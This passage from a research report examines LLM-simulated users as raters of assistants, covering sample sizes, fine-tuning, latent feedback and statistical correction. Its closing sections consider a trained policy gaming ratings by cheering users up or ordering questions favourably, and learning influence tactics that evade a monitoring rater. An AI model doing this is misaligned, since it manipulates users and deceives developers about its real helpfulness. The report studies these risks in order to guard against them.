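To have an 80% chance of detecting a human effect of size *d* at the 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people in each of two equal groups. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The last column uses the 11 dollars per conversation that Dou and colleagues paid.

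| Human effect (*d*) | People per group | People in total | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 350 | $3,900 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 780 | $8,600 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 | $35,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. An experiment with about 118 people per group, as in the 2025 precedent, would reliably detect only effects of about 0.36 or more, and most mood effects in recent studies are smaller than that. By the formula, an experiment would need about 245,000 people per group to detect an effect as small as that of sunshine on life satisfaction in Australia.

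A study that varies three contexts at once can estimate all three effects with the same 780 people, because half of them receive each version of each context.

#### Comparing two effects

Comparing a human effect with a simulated one usually takes more people than detecting the human effect, because the difference between the two is often smaller than the human effect. Suppose the human effect is 0.2 and the simulated one is 0.1, both in human standard deviations. Even if the developer knew the simulated effect exactly, detecting the difference of 0.1 would take 1,570 people per group, four times as many as detecting the human effect. If the simulated estimate were as noisy as the human one, the number would double to 3,140 per group.

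Large exaggerations take far fewer people to detect. If the simulated effect is 0.8 and the human effect is 0.2, the difference is 0.6, and about 44 people per group are enough. Strong exaggeration could also do the most harm in training. A pilot with 100 people per group could rule out the worst simulators before developers pay for a larger study.

Showing that a simulator matches people is harder. An experiment may find no significant difference only because it was too small. To have an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal effects lie within 0.1 of each other, with the usual 5% risk of error, a developer needs about 1,700 people per group, again assuming that the simulated effect is known exactly.

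#### Why more simulated ratings do not help much

Simulated ratings cost almost nothing, but in the invented example, collecting a million of them would narrow the interval for the difference only from 0.10–0.70 to 0.12–0.68. The simulated standard error would shrink to nearly zero, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty would come from the human sample.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, explain the limit by splitting a simulated rating into two parts:

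simulated rating = the model's average response to this person and condition + random variation between draws.

Averaging many draws is worth doing because it removes random variation, but it leaves the model's average response unchanged, including any exaggerated reaction to bad news. Pooling 400 people with 40,000 simulated users and treating them all as participants would be worse, because the estimate would be almost entirely the simulator's effect and its confidence interval would be misleadingly narrow.

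### What the available remedies fix

No known study has tested any of the main remedies on mood, question-order or anchoring effects in ratings of an assistant. The evidence for each remedy comes from its success on other problems.

#### Fine-tuning on people's messages and answers

Fine-tuning on real messages can make a simulated user write much more like a person, and in one case it also corrected a bias in evaluation. *AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) simulated people using a conversational search engine. A prompted model wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. A classifier could distinguish the model's messages from real ones with every prompt the researchers tried. After fine-tuning, the classifier did no better than guessing.

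They then looked at turns where real users' queries found little. The prompted simulator overestimated search quality by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling it to write briefly reduced the error to 0.087, and fine-tuning reduced it to 0.014, which was not clearly different from zero. Making the simulator more realistic helped here, unlike in Li and Ji's study, probably because the bias came from the wording of the messages and fine-tuning changed that wording. Zerhoudi and colleagues left the study of satisfaction for future work. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator also produced an assistant that people preferred, but the improvement came from the simulator's messages, not its ratings.

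Ordinary chat logs are a poor source for learning context effects, because nobody assigned the users' moods at random. Training on randomised experiments avoids this problem. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) reports that such training improved a model's estimates of the distribution of people's answers by 71% in experimental conditions that were not in its training data. This is promising, but Li and Ji's results suggest that estimating distributions better doesn't guarantee estimating effects better. A developer would have to include experiments on mood and order in the training data, then test the simulator on contexts that were left out.

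#### Latent feedback

Naous and colleagues built simulators that write a private evaluation, including a rating, before each message. They compared these ratings with the ones people gave in Dou and colleagues' 909 conversations. The table shows rank correlations for simulators based on Google's Gemma 3 models.

| Model size | Prompted simulator | With latent feedback | Difference (95% interval) |
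|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.140 (0.067 to 0.214) |
| 12 billion | 0.295 | 0.401 | 0.106 (0.039 to 0.174) |
| 27 billion | 0.343 | 0.383 | 0.040 (−0.019 to 0.100) |

The training clearly helped the two smaller models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, mainly in conversations about writing documents. The differences for maths tutoring were not significant. The largest model gained no significant advantage from the training, and larger trained simulators were hardly better than small ones.

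These correlations measure how well a simulator ranks conversations, not how it reacts to a changed context. The method also gives every turn's rating equal weight, so if people give extra weight to the last few replies, the average will miss part of that recency effect even when each rating is accurate.

Another of their experiments suggests that the simulator with the most realistic messages does not necessarily give the best ratings. A 12-billion-parameter simulator trained to produce only a rating before each message agreed slightly better with the reference ratings than the full version did (0.447 versus 0.426), but its messages were less realistic (0.80 versus 0.86 on a measure of similarity to human text). The reference ratings came from Gemini, not from people.

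#### Statistical correction

Statistical correction leaves the simulator as it is and uses a human sample to correct the estimate. In prediction-powered inference, one of the methods that Hullman and colleagues review, researchers simulate every person in the human experiment and also a much larger number of similar people. For a context effect, the estimate is

corrected effect = human effect − *λ* × (simulated effect for the same people − simulated effect for the larger sample).

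Suppose the human effect is −0.20, the simulated effect is −0.70 for the same people and −0.60 for the larger sample, and *λ* is 0.3. The difference between the simulated effects implies that this human sample happened to react more strongly than usual, so the estimate moves towards zero, to −0.17. The simulator's general exaggeration appears in both terms in the brackets and cancels out. If the simulator's predictions are useless, the method sets *λ* close to 0 and relies on the human data. CALM, a related method in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025), also gives valid estimates when the model's predictions are biased.

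The gains in precision are modest so far. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In another application, the gain was up to 14%. With a very large simulated sample, the effective number of people is roughly *n* / (1 − *r*²), where *n* is the actual number of people and *r* is the correlation between human and simulated ratings within each condition. If *r* were 0.4, 390 people would count as about 464, and an experiment that needs 1,570 people without simulation would still need more than 1,300.

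A more ambitious approach is to learn to predict human ratings from simulated ones, then run new experiments on simulated users alone. Persson and colleagues tried this calibration on data from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of tests of online headlines. Before calibration, the simulated effect was 39% as large as the human one, and calibration removed the difference.

Converting simulated ratings to human ratings works only if a given simulated rating corresponds to the same human rating in every condition, an assumption called surrogacy. Context effects could easily violate this assumption. Suppose simulated ratings fall by 0.6 points both when a reply gets worse and when the user mentions bad news, while human ratings fall by 0.6 for the worse reply and only 0.2 for the bad news. A conversion that uses the rating alone can't be right in both cases. If the simulator ignores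 mood, its ratings can't be used to recover the effect of mood on human ratings.

The relationship between simulated and human ratings must also stay the same in the new experiment. That is hard to guarantee during training, when the policy keeps changing. Persson and colleagues conclude that new interventions still need human testing.

### Faithful raters and bias-free raters

A developer testing an assistant has good reason to want a simulated user with human context effects. Unlike a simulator without them, it can reveal that people's ratings are inflated, and the developer can then vary the context to find the cause. It would also better predict how customers will rate the assistant.

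The case for a rater that ignores irrelevant context is stronger in training. Such a rater does not reward the policy for cheering users up before a rating or asking questions in a favourable order. With a rater that reproduces human context effects, the policy could learn tactics that also raise ratings from real people.

The main objection to bias-free raters is that a user's mood can be a bias when rating tax advice but is what a rating of emotional support should measure. Hiding the earlier conversation from the judge is a simple way to remove bias, but it can also remove information the judge needs. For example, if a user mentions that their dog died and then asks a tax question, a judge that sees only the question won't be influenced by the death but will also miss that the assistant ignored the user's distress.

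A bias-free rater also has no obvious human benchmark, because people always rate in some context. A partial solution is to average people's ratings across the contexts in the matched experiment. If they give the same conversation 7.1 after a neutral exchange and 6.9 after an upsetting one, a bias-free rater should give it about 7.0 after either. Averaging accounts only for the contexts that the experimenters varied. The rater must also distinguish good replies from bad ones as sharply as people do, since a rater that gave everything a 7 would show no context effects either.

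Zerhoudi and colleagues cite work showing that the aims of training and evaluation can differ, so one simulator need not serve both. A developer could use a realistic simulator to write the user's messages and a bias-free judge to set the reward, and reserve a faithful rater for tests. Suppose that during training the judge's average rating rises from 7.0 to 7.3 and the faithful rater's from 7.2 to 7.9. The gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.6, which suggests that 0.4 points of the faithful rater's increase came from context rather than better help.

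The developer would have to keep the faithful rater out of the reward. A policy penalised for the gap might learn to influence people in ways that the faithful rater doesn't register, and the gap would no longer be a reliable warning. No known study has tried this arrangement for mood or question order.
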